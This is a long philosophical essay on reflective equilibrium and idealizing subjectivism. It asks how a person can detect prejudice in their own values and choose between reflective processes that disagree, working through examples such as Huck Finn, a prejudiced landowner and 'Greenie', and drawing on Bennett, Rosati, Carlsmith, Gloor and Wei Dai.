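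Bennett thinks principle should sometimes override sympathy, however. A mother may have to hand her sick, screaming child to a doctor when everything she feels makes her want to hold on. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things there should not have let them turn him into a pacifist. Principles also protect people from acting badly when their sympathies fail because they are angry, depressed or self-centred. So he gives sympathy the same standing that a cherished value has in meta-reflective equilibrium.

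Huck's case answers part of the critic's objection. Huck acts better than he would if he followed his moral principles, because he gives weight to an attachment that is wrong by those principles. A rule against counting such attachments would help Conrad's daughter, but it would also lead Huck to return Jim to slavery.

### When the feeling is the prejudice

Bennett chose cases in which his readers already know which side is right. We can reverse Huck's case. Imagine a boy in a free state whose parents have taught him that slavery is wrong, and who can explain why. A runaway asks him for shelter, and he agrees. But he feels disgust at sharing his room with a black man, and he pities the old woman who will lose the most valuable thing she owns. When the slave hunters come to the door, he can't bring himself to lie to them, and afterwards he blames himself for being weak. Like Huck, he acts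 on his feelings against his reasons. Advising both boys to trust their feelings would lead Huck to protect Jim, but it would lead this boy to betray the runaway.

The boy's pity for the old woman is sympathy, so Bennett could not exclude it by replying that only sympathy, and not disgust, should correct our principles. Huck has similar feelings. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, observes that when Jim talks about freeing his children, Huck sympathises with their owner, whom he has never met, but not with Jim's family.

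Huck does much worse near the end of the novel, when Jim is a prisoner on a plantation. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure stories, so they leave him locked up for three weeks. They fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck remarks that nothing could have worked better. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral assumptions often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies can't reliably check those assumptions. He also cites work in moral psychology by Bloom and Prinz, who stress how much prejudice and parochial habits shape empathy.

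Clarke's criticism applies most strongly to feelings that agree with a person's principles. Huck's pity for the slave owner adds nothing to the case for slavery if he feels it only because he learned to regard slaves as property. His reluctance to betray Jim conflicts with what he learned, so it probably has some other source, such as their weeks together on the raft. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realising it. Clarke thinks Huck has concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves, which would explain his later cruelty. On either reading, Huck has learned something about Jim that his principles left out. But the boy in the free state also has feelings that conflict with his upbringing, and he may have picked them up from racist neighbours. A conflict suggests that the feeling and the principle have different sources,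 but it doesn't show which source is better.

Huck might have done better if he had thought about his reluctance as well as acting on it. Clarke believes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome wrong assumptions. Huck had some of what he needed for such deliberation, since he disapproved of selling slaves away from their families and must have known that abolitionists considered slavery immoral. But he had resolved to do whatever was handiest, so he went along with Sawyer's plans.

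### Careful reflection from a terrible start

Deliberation may not help someone whose starting point is bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the standard account of reflective equilibrium would have to admit the judgment that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions on considered judgments concern the person's situation and state of mind. A man could be well informed, calm and confident, have nothing to gain, and still make this judgment. If he held on to it, he could revise his principles and other judgments until everything fitted together, and so reach an abhorrent conclusion by following the method perfectly.

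A second-level test would not help someone who has already adjusted everything else he cares about to suit random killing. It helps Conrad more, because he still has commitments that his contempt hasn't shaped.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that critics who object to what goes into the process tend to neglect what happens during it, when the man would have to face every relevant argument against random killing. They add that excluding bad judgments in advance would require standards that might conflict with the theories he would accept after reflection. In Huck's Missouri, for example, respectable people would have excluded sympathy for runaways. Knight once accepted a rule requiring considered judgments to be free of logical and factual errors, but later came to doubt that there should be such a rule. He also compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment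 to creationism, whose conclusions we wouldn't blame on the scientific method.

The comparison defends the method, but it doesn't help a person find out whether they are like the creationist. In an earlier paper, Knight answers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer's related charge that reflective equilibrium may only rearrange prejudices. He would have people find out what others think, inside and outside their own society, try to explain the differences, and consider theories about how social background influences moral opinions. Someone who does this is likely to notice when one of their beliefs depends on outmoded ideas about religion or sex. Knight accepts that some people will rationalise their prejudices and keep them, but he thinks no other method could do much better.

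Michael DePaul's radical version of reflective equilibrium gives people the best chance of escaping a prejudice, because it allows a complete conversion. According to Knight, the conservative version seems to assume that people start an inquiry with as much moral truth as they will ever have. In the radical version, Conrad's view of rank could change after a winter working beside the farmhand, even if nobody had given him an argument or found a contradiction in his beliefs.

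But a winter with the wrong companions could turn a kind man into a bigot. DePaul recognises this danger. He wants people to consider how their lives, and the books, films and plays they know, have affected their capacity for moral judgment, and to make sure that it is neither naive nor corrupted. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* similarly argues that whether a conversion is justified depends partly on the mechanism that produced it. Conrad and his daughter would still disagree, because he would call the winter corrupting and she would say that he had been naive until then.

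Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, which is a reason to be wary even of reflection that nobody has corrupted. He was thinking of concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage, which both describe and evaluate an action. People who have never questioned these concepts can apply them accurately, and Williams thought that in doing so they could know, for instance, that a certain act was treacherous. If reflection leads them to stop using the concept, they lose that knowledge, even though they haven't discovered that the act wasn't treacherous.

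Anna could lose knowledge in this way. She now knows that dropping Tom would be a betrayal. After completing her routine, she would compare people's needs and no longer think about betrayal, although nothing in the routine would have shown that she was wrong about it. But Conrad and his friends also have a concept, "ill-bred", which they apply very consistently. If Anna knows what counts as a betrayal, it is hard to see why Conrad doesn't know who is ill-bred, and he would lose that knowledge if he stopped thinking in such terms. Most of us would be glad if he stopped. So a person can lose knowledge of the kind Williams described and be better off for it. Williams himself didn't think that people could simply return to an unreflective life.

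Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, suggests that people treat equilibrium as a warning. When all their views fit together, they should start trying out alien and critical views as if these were their own. He builds on a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, who think that people can take in criticism of their deepest commitments if it comes from someone they trust enough. Conrad might be able to take in a criticism from his daughter that he could not accept from a stranger. The proposal is promising for someone as settled as Conrad, but it depends on whom a person trusts, and that trust can be misplaced, as Huck's was in Sawyer.

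### Some tests and where they fail

Conrad and Anna could test whether a value they are defending is a prejudice by asking whether they would still hold it if they knew where it came from. If Conrad learned that his great-grandfather had invented the family's noble ancestry to win a lawsuit, his pride might collapse, and rightly so. But a prejudice can also pass this test, since Conrad may already know that he learned contempt from his grandfather at the dinner table and cherish it more for that reason.

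People can also abandon good values because of where they came from. A woman might discover that she began campaigning against child labour to annoy her father, who owned a mill, and give up the campaign in embarrassment even though children still worked there. In a passage that Knight quotes, Singer traces moral intuitions to discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed to survive. Loyalty to friends may well have begun as one of those customs. If Anna and Conrad rejected every value with a history like that, Anna would lose her loyalty as well as Conrad his contempt.

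They could ask instead whether their other values support the one in question. This would expose an isolated prejudice, but Conrad's devotion to his parents, care for the estate and sense of duty to his tenants all support his. By this test, Huck should have turned Jim in, because almost nothing else he valued supported his reluctance to betray him. Himmler should have ignored his nausea, because his ideas about duty, greatness and the nation supported his policies.

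Daniels's independence requirement improves the test a little. Conrad thinks labourers are dishonest, but if he thinks so only because he despises them, this belief adds no support to his contempt. He can also ask whether the values that do support his pride depend on it. He could honour his parents and look after his tenants without despising anyone. Anna, by contrast, could hardly go on being Tom's friend if she thought she owed him nothing. But in some lives marriage, work, worship and almost everything else depend on rank, so a person who gave up the prejudice would have to change all the rest.

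The most promising test is whether the person would lose the value by understanding something better. Conrad might get to know the farmhand's family and find that they keep their promises and grieve for their dead as his own family does. If his contempt faded as a result, he would have a good explanation of why he had been wrong.

Yet people can learn a great deal and still keep a prejudice by making exceptions to it. Huck hears Jim mourning for his wife and children, and concludes that Jim cares about them as much as white people care about theirs. Later, when Jim gives up his best chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Sawyer, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". Clarke argues that this lets Huck admire Jim while still believing that other black people are inferior. He compares this exception to apartheid South Africa's classing of some foreigners as honorary whites. Conrad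 could likewise decide that his future son-in-law is one of nature's gentlemen and still despise the rest of the village.

Better understanding can also weaken a good value. An aid worker who learns how often officials steal food supplies may stop caring about the people the food was meant for, even though they are just as hungry as before. It is also often unclear what counts as understanding. Owen came to reject the glorification of war because of what he saw. Another soldier might have come home from the same trench hating all Germans, and he too could say that he now knew what war was really like.

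Finally, they could ask whether they would accept the same complaint from someone with opposite values. Suppose a young labourer takes pride in hating landowners, and refuses to consider their side because he would lose his hatred. If Conrad thinks the labourer should consider their side anyway, he is making an exception for himself. Anna does better, since she can accept that a committed impartialist has a reason to doubt a process that would make him favour his friends.

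A consistent bigot, however, would pass this test. Conrad might say that every class should keep to its own and despise the others, and that the labourer is right to protect his hatred. A decent person might fail, because she may distrust any process that would make her cruel but see no reason for a torturer to distrust one that would make him kind. She could concede that the torturer has a reason by his own standards, but Conrad could concede the same to his opponents, so this would not show that her values were better than Conrad's.

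### What subjectivists and realists can say

Suppose Conrad passes every test. He knows where his contempt came from, everything else he values supports it, he has lived among labourers without changing his mind, and he allows labourers to despise him in return. A realist can still say he is wrong. Passing the tests would then be evidence in his favour, but other evidence could outweigh it, and Huck's reluctance could be a response to something true that his principles missed. But the realist has to explain why we should trust such responses in Huck and not in Conrad. Conrad may be a realist too, and believe that his view of rank is true.

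A subjectivist has to admit that Conrad, as described, may be making no mistake by his own standards. But this is true of fewer people than it might seem, because most contempt rests partly on false beliefs about its targets, and most bigots also care about things their prejudice damages, as the real Conrad does when he thinks about his daughter. A subjectivist can point to these errors and conflicts as easily as a realist can.

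A subjectivist also doesn't have to approve of someone who has no such errors or conflicts. Bennett says that when he calls a morality bad, he can only mean that he deeply disapproves of its principles. He doesn't claim he can prove that his own are better, but he still condemns Himmler. Anna can likewise judge Conrad by her own values, so if she cares about the villagers, she has a reason to oppose him whatever he would think after reflection.

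A subjectivist has more trouble explaining how Anna could find a prejudice of her own. Bennett observes that nobody can coherently declare their own morality bad, just as nobody can coherently say "I believe this, but it is false." He still thinks his morality could improve, meaning that he could revise it in ways he would afterwards be glad of. But successfully brainwashed people are glad of their changes too, so Bennett's definition needs to restrict how the changes come about. A realist can require that the changes bring a person closer to the truth about value, whereas a subjectivist can only appeal to Anna's other attitudes, and she may share a prejudice with everyone she would think of asking.

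## Choosing between reflective processes that disagree

Suppose Anna has repaired her routine, looked hard for prejudices in herself, and still has two ways of reflecting that she can't fault. In the first, she keeps all her opinions, including those in which she has a personal stake, and looks for a fairly simple principle that fits most of them. She would conclude that Tom comes first only when a stranger's need is no greater than his. In the second, she spends a year talking through difficult cases with people whose judgment she respects, and would conclude that Tom comes first unless a stranger's life is at risk. She would lose much of her loyalty if she reached the first conclusion, and much of her concern for strangers if she reached the second. She cherishes both, so she has a reason to doubt each process. She could ask an improved version of herself to decide, but each process would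 produce a different improved version.

### Conditions that the ordinary person would accept

*Internalism and the Good for a Person* (Rosati 1996) makes a person's good depend on both her actual attitudes and those she would have under improved conditions. *Internalism* about a person's good is roughly the view that something can be good for a person only if she could care about it. The view needs to specify the conditions under which she would care, because a hypnotist could make someone care about almost anything. In Rosati's *two-tier* version, something can be good for Anna only if, under suitable conditions, she would care about it on behalf of her actual self. Conditions are suitable only if Anna cares what she would want under them when she is calm and has considered the information readily available to her. If she doesn't care, in that calm state, what she would want after a month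 without sleep, then going a month without sleep is not a suitable condition.

This is very close to a second-level test, because the ordinary person judges the idealization by what matters to her now. But a set of conditions either meets Rosati's requirement or doesn't, whereas someone who practises meta-reflective equilibrium weighs reasons for and against a process. Anna might care a great deal about what a year of conversation would lead her to want, and still think that losing her concern for strangers was a strong reason against following it.

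Rosati's requirement doesn't settle Anna's choice either, because she cares about the results of both her processes and so both meet it. Rosati offered five arguments for internalism, and at least one critic has rejected all five while granting that the two-tier version would be the best way to state the view. Even if the arguments succeed, they establish only a condition on what can be good for a person, and several incompatible ways of living could meet that condition.

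A standpoint that took in every reflective process might settle disagreements between them, but it is doubtful that anyone could occupy it. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person would understand each of her possible lives as she would if she were living it. She would know what a religious life was like for the believer she might have become, and what various secular lives were like for her other possible selves. But a believer may see her whole life as a response to God, and someone who sees that life as one option among several no longer sees it as the believer does.

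### Greenie and her ideal selves

A 2022 paper in *Synthese* develops this difficulty into a general problem for idealizing subjectivists. It concerns *rational underdetermination*, which occurs when a person's reasons support several options but don't determine which to take. Someone who can't decide between two cereals can sensibly toss a coin, but doing the same for two careers seems frivolous. Joshua Gert had suggested that subjectivists should face less underdetermination than people who believe in objective values, since desires can plausibly be ranked by strength.

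Idealization weakens this advantage. It removes some options, such as childhood plans to become a pirate, but it also adds options the person has never thought of. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit has a reason to try one if she would love it, and the same goes for Morris dancing and entire ways of life.

The paper's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist, with close friends in the movement and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in objective values can rule this out because it is wrong to kill people, but a subjectivist can do so only on the basis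 of Greenie's own attitudes.

If one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives and found them equally good, she would have no advice to give. If no single mind could appreciate them all, Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree, even though they all started as the same woman. The conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life.

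An ideal self also doesn't have to keep everything Greenie values. One might care less about her health because neglecting it lets her achieve much more for the environment. The paper rejects choosing between the ideal selves by asking which keeps most of Greenie's present values. It is unclear whether to count values by number, by strength or by how long she has held them, and several ideal selves might tie on any measure. We idealize because her present attitudes contain mistakes, so closeness to them is not a merit in itself. And every ideal self is a well-informed, consistent Greenie, so none is more truly her than the others.

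In meta-reflective equilibrium, the loss of a cherished value is only one reason against a process, and its weight depends on how the loss comes about. These objections would also defeat meta-reflective equilibrium if it required Anna to follow whichever process preserved the most of her values. It doesn't, so she can't expect to settle her case by counting the values each process would leave intact.

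### A vote or a trustee

The paper considers two solutions. On the *democratic* solution, Greenie should do whatever her ideal selves would choose together by voting. The result depends on the voting rule, as a small invented example shows. Seven ideal selves rank three careers:

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eco-terrorism | Conservation | Banking |
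| 2 | Conservation | Banking | Eco-terrorism |
| 2 | Banking | Conservation | Eco-terrorism |

If each votes only for her first choice, eco-terrorism wins with three votes, although four of the seven rank it last. Under a *Borda count*, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. Conservation wins with nine points, and the other two careers get six each. The Borda result fits the paper's tentative suggestion that voting would tend to favour moderate options.

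But the result also depends on which of Greenie's possible selves get a vote. Suppose we distinguish four more eco-terrorists, who have the same ranking as the other three and differ only in which power station they would attack first. Eco-terrorism now wins the Borda count by 14 points to 13. It is hard to see what fact about Greenie could determine how finely to divide her possible selves.

The paper is fairly optimistic that some voting procedure could solve the technical problems with the democratic solution. It objects mainly that ordinary people could never carry out the calculation, and that the result might not motivate them. Even if Greenie somehow learned which option won, she could feel no inclination to act on it, because her ideal selves might have backed it for incompatible reasons. This is a problem for the many subjectivists who adopted their view because they wanted a person's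 reasons to be connected with what moves that person.

The paper's preferred solution is *trusteeship*, on which Greenie should follow the ideal self she would choose if she could survey them all. Like the trustee of an estate, the ideal self then acts in Greenie's interests without having to follow her present wishes. The actual Greenie is completely free to choose the trustee.

A critic might say that Greenie could then never go wrong, since she could commit to the marine biologist's plan, start acting on the banker's, and still be following an ideal self. The paper replies that a commitment changes which ideal selves she has. Once she has enrolled on a biology course, any idealization has to start from a woman who has enrolled and may value keeping her commitments. She makes no mistake by switching to banking if an ideal self who took all this into account would still recommend it. But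 she can't rely on the advice the banker would have given before she enrolled.

### Whether the uninformed self gets the last word

Trusteeship gives the actual Greenie the final decision. This seems to defeat the purpose of idealizing, since we turned to her ideal selves because she is ignorant and inconsistent. The paper's answer is that she decides only after idealization has narrowed the options. She is like a patient choosing between treatments that the doctors consider equally good, who knows less medicine than they do but isn't overruling them.

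The comparison is only partly convincing. Doctors check that a treatment is safe, whereas idealization checks only that Greenie's ideal selves are informed and consistent, and the eco-terrorist self passes. In the paper, Greenie contemplates this self and feels, in a rush, that it is what she has been looking for all along. But she may be picturing the excitement of that life and not the years in hiding. If so, she wants the life because she imagines it wrongly, and idealization should correct that kind of mistake. We could tell her more about each ideal self before she chooses, but her choice may depend on how much we tell her and in what order.

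Trusteeship also requires Greenie to have a definite response to the full range of ideal selves. The paper accepts that the problem would remain if her response were indeterminate too. Carlsmith's example of Bob, whose preferred moral parliament depends on what he eats for breakfast, suggests that some people's responses would be indeterminate.

Giving the decision to an ideal self wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would first have to pick which ideal self. Greenie can only try to make a better-informed choice. People already do this on a small scale when they turn down a powerful job because they wouldn't like who they would have to become to succeed in it.

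Under trusteeship, Greenie has to choose one of her ideal selves, so if all of them had stopped caring about her elderly parents, she would have to accept advice from someone who didn't care about them. Meta-reflective equilibrium would also let her treat that shared loss as a reason to doubt the way she had idealized herself.

### Advisers instead of authorities

Carlsmith also leaves the decision with the actual person, but he reaches this view by asking what it would be like to be fully idealized. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, he contrasts *passive* and *active* ethics. In passive ethics, a person treats every choice as an attempt to match an existing standard. Realists often think of value this way, and Carlsmith points out that idealizing subjectivists can too, with their idealized attitudes as the standard.

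Carlsmith uses an extreme case to show how this can go wrong. Suppose Anna should do whatever she would do if she had full information. She acquires full information and asks what to do about Tom. The answer is whatever she would do in this situation, but she is already in it and is waiting for the answer before she acts. She can simply choose, and her choice will be right by definition, but the standard can't help her decide what to choose. He notes that some versions of idealizing subjectivism avoid this loop, for example by appealing to desires, which can arise without anybody choosing them.

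He concludes that subjectivists need to make choices that create a standard rather than merely conform to one. He expects people to need such choices throughout their reflection, including in deciding which books to read and which influences to trust. This brings his view closer than many subjectivists acknowledge to existentialism, which holds that people make themselves who they are by choosing.

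On this view, idealized selves are still useful as advisers. Carlsmith extends his thought experiment about a ghost version of himself by letting the ghost make copies, invite any actual or possible person into its realm, and build a civilization. When one copy tries out a risky idea or alters its own mind, a crowd of others watches over it. The ghosts continue for as long as they like, then report what they value. If their report had to define what was valuable for him, Carlsmith would worry about how they had organised themselves and whether a slightly different start would have changed the answer. But he can treat them as advisers, admiring their caution and courage without having to accept their conclusions.

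One reader of his essay suggested a further safeguard. Several explorers could follow a dangerous line of thought in a locked room, and a supervisor would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test while denying they had met a harmful idea. This would catch explorers who knew that something had gone wrong, but it would fail if a harmful idea had convinced all of them that it was harmless.

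Anna could treat her two processes in the same way. She might take her more impartial self's advice about money, since strangers can use money just as well as Tom can, and her more loyal self's advice about time, since a stranger has less use for her company on a Sunday than Tom does. She couldn't combine them like this if either process defined what was valuable for her.

Another reader objected that nobody can pick advisers neutrally, because a person's history influences which ones appeal to them. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't meant the ghosts to solve the problem of disagreement. He was distinguishing taking responsibility for a decision, with whatever advice one wants, from needing some group of ghosts to have already defined the right answer.

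### Whether a creative choice can be mistaken

Carlsmith says that a choice of this kind is "in a sense" infallible. Yet he objected to making procedural attitudes infallible, because people would have nothing left to judge them by. Anna could fairly ask why her choice between two processes should count as infallible when her endorsement of the routine did not.

On the most favourable reading, the two claims are about different things. If Anna's endorsement were infallible, one of her existing attitudes would overrule the others before she had considered them. When she makes a creative choice, she has already considered her loyalty, her concern for strangers and what she knows about each process, and together they leave the question open, so there is no existing answer for her to get wrong. Similarly, parents who name a baby can't get the name wrong in the way that a clerk copying it onto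 a form can. But they may not know what the name means in the country they are moving to, and they can change it later. So Anna's choice could be infallible in this limited sense and still rest on a factual error or need revising.

Carlsmith's worry about his moral parliament, which full information would not remove, counts against this reading. Anna too might worry, the morning after her choice, that she had chosen wrongly. If her worry makes sense, her choice was fallible. If it doesn't, it is unclear why Carlsmith's worry about the parliament did, and his objection loses much of its support. He could reply that such worries show only that the person hasn't finished choosing. But people who regret a choice like this often think they were wrong, not merely that they would now choose differently.

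He also says that a person can reject their idealized self even if every idealization procedure leads to it. In that case, the person's idealized attitudes settle every question, so he doesn't restrict creative choices to questions that those attitudes leave unsettled. If Anna could choose against everything her attitudes support without being mistaken, her choice would have the same authority that he refused to give her endorsement of the routine.

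The two claims are consistent if Anna can reject an idealized self only because of something she cares about now. Carlsmith's friend could reject his Voldemort self on that basis, since he presumably cares about the people Voldemort would kill. A choice could then be mistaken if it clashed with what the person cared about on balance, and it would be "infallible" only where those concerns gave no answer. This seems to be the best version of the view, though it is more cautious than some of what Carlsmith writes, and he says he has no worked-out account. He does expect creative choices to differ from picking between two identical tins of soup, because the person isn't indifferent. Anna may find it hard to tell whether her attitudes leave the question open or she has just stopped examining them.

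### Treating the ideal self as a stopgap

Wei Dai asked Carlsmith whether idealizing subjectivism might be only an "interim meta-ethics", to use until people understand the nature of morality. He compared it with the view that people should believe whatever their idealized selves would believe about mathematics and science. That view is unattractive now, but it might have been useful when people were much more confused about both subjects. On the interim view, Anna's choice between her processes would be a guess at the right answer and wouldn't create it, so she would have a reason to prefer whichever process was easier to reverse.

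Carlsmith once thought of idealizing subjectivism in roughly this way, but he now considers realism unlikely. One of his reasons is that realists who believe in moral facts beyond the natural world can hardly explain why our moral beliefs would match those facts. Dai considers this weak evidence, because there may be an explanation that people haven't been clever enough to find. How provisional Anna should consider her choice depends partly on which of them is right.

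An idealized self looks more useful as a guide to facts. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes a principle called *Ideal Reflection*, on which people's expectations should match their best guess about the expectations of an ideal agent. This agent has the same evidence but reasons far better. Clifton wanted to make sense of how effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, talk about "the" expected value of a project. If E is a person's expectation and E* is the ideal agent's, then for any two quantities X and Y:

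E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

Suppose Anna is choosing between donating to a clinic and donating to a food bank. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an ideal agent would expect her donation to the clinic to help ten people, and a 40 per cent chance that it would expect two. She should then expect that donation to help 6.8 people. If she is sure that the agent would expect the food bank to help six, she should expect the clinic to do more good.

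This is deference about a fact, namely how many people the clinic would help. But Clifton points out that we would have to specify the ideal agent through some process of reflection, and cites Carlsmith's doubt that any one process is privileged. If Anna idealized her reasoning differently, the 60 and 40 per cent might swap. Her expectation for the clinic would then fall to 5.2, and she should favour the food bank. The principle helps her even less with Tom, because her impartial and loyal selves could agree about every consequence of a loan and still disagree about whether to make it.

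### Staying open or forming convictions

Anna also has to decide how long to leave the question open. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes *open-minded* reflection, in which a person learns as much as possible before favouring any view, from *conservative* reflection, in which they protect some opinions, which he calls convictions, from the start. The two strategies are ends of a spectrum, and Gloor thinks hardly anyone should be at either extreme.

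Conservative reflection can preserve a mistake. Gloor observes that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to recognise moral catastrophes happening around them. If Conrad decided early enough to protect his contempt for labourers as a conviction, he would never seriously consider the arguments against it.

Someone who reflects with an open mind may make the opposite mistake and lose a good conviction for a bad reason. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with unlimited time, a superintelligent AI adviser, and virtual reality in which copies of the person can try out other lives. Even there, the person would have to make many decisions that could affect the result. Living alone might make them lonely, but companions would influence them. If the retreat paused the world's emergencies, someone who had devoted themselves to a cause out of desperation might stop feeling its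 importance. A person might also try a sweet so delicious that they would give up all their other values for more of it, and think they had discovered a new morality.

Open-minded reflection may also fail to produce an answer. At some point the person has to start forming convictions, and Gloor doubts that more information would make it obvious which to form. If the results varied with small changes in the set-up, the person would have *under-defined* values, meaning that nothing about the person determined which set of values was theirs. Gloor thinks this isn't necessarily a problem if the person understands and accepts the possibility. But he sees no reason to assume that people are better at designing a long series of experiments on themselves than at judging moral questions they have thought about for years.

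Gloor disagrees with some people's argument that open-mindedness is the safer bet. They argue that if different ways of reflecting all lead to the same values, someone who sticks to their convictions may miss the right answer. If they lead to different values, no answer is better than another, so the person loses nothing by being open-minded. Gloor rejects this second part because someone who already has a conviction could lose it and get a more or less arbitrary replacement, which is a real loss by their present values. He compares such a person to a runner who learns that "fitness" can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. The runner can keep training for marathons without thinking that sprinters are making a mistake.

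Suppose Anna thinks open-minded reflection has a 30 per cent chance of correcting a mistake in her loyalty and a 20 per cent chance of destroying the loyalty without correcting anything. If the gain and the loss would be equally large, she should be open-minded. But if the chance of a correction were only 10 per cent, she should protect her loyalty. So her confidence in a value affects how much reflection she should risk, though Conrad, who is very confident, would get the same advice. In a reply to Gloor, Carlsmith agreed that confidence seems to favour conservative reflection, but thought that very uncertain people might reasonably choose it too.

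Gloor and Wei Dai returned to the question in 2025 in the comments on another writer's forum post, *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*. Gloor prefers to call morality "real but under-defined". He thinks some answers are clearly wrong and several others are defensible. He also argued that reasoning never ends unless people commit to some basic assumptions, so he may as well trust some of his intuitions now. Dai asked why he should do so now, when people may later be able to find out what they would conclude from a given set of assumptions after a hundred years of thought. We wouldn't want people a thousand years ago to have fixed their assumptions permanently, and our successors may think the same about us. Gloor replied that some choices already seem clear to him, and that he could never have put so much energy into philosophy if he had felt obliged to stay uncertain about most of it.

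Dai's question is hard to answer for anyone who wants to make a commitment irreversible. But the forecasts he describes would not settle Anna's choice, since she already knows where both her processes lead. She also can't assume that later views will be wiser. In a draft he posted in the same discussion, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Dai worries that competition for status can push a value to absurd extremes while the people involved experience it as moral progress. His example is children's duty to their parents in China, which became so demanding that people admired someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

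Anna can also act on her loyalty without committing to it permanently. She can visit Tom this Sunday and keep asking how much she owes him. If she stopped visiting until she had better ways to reflect, the friendship might end before she finished reflecting, even though neither process had led her to conclude that she should give it up.
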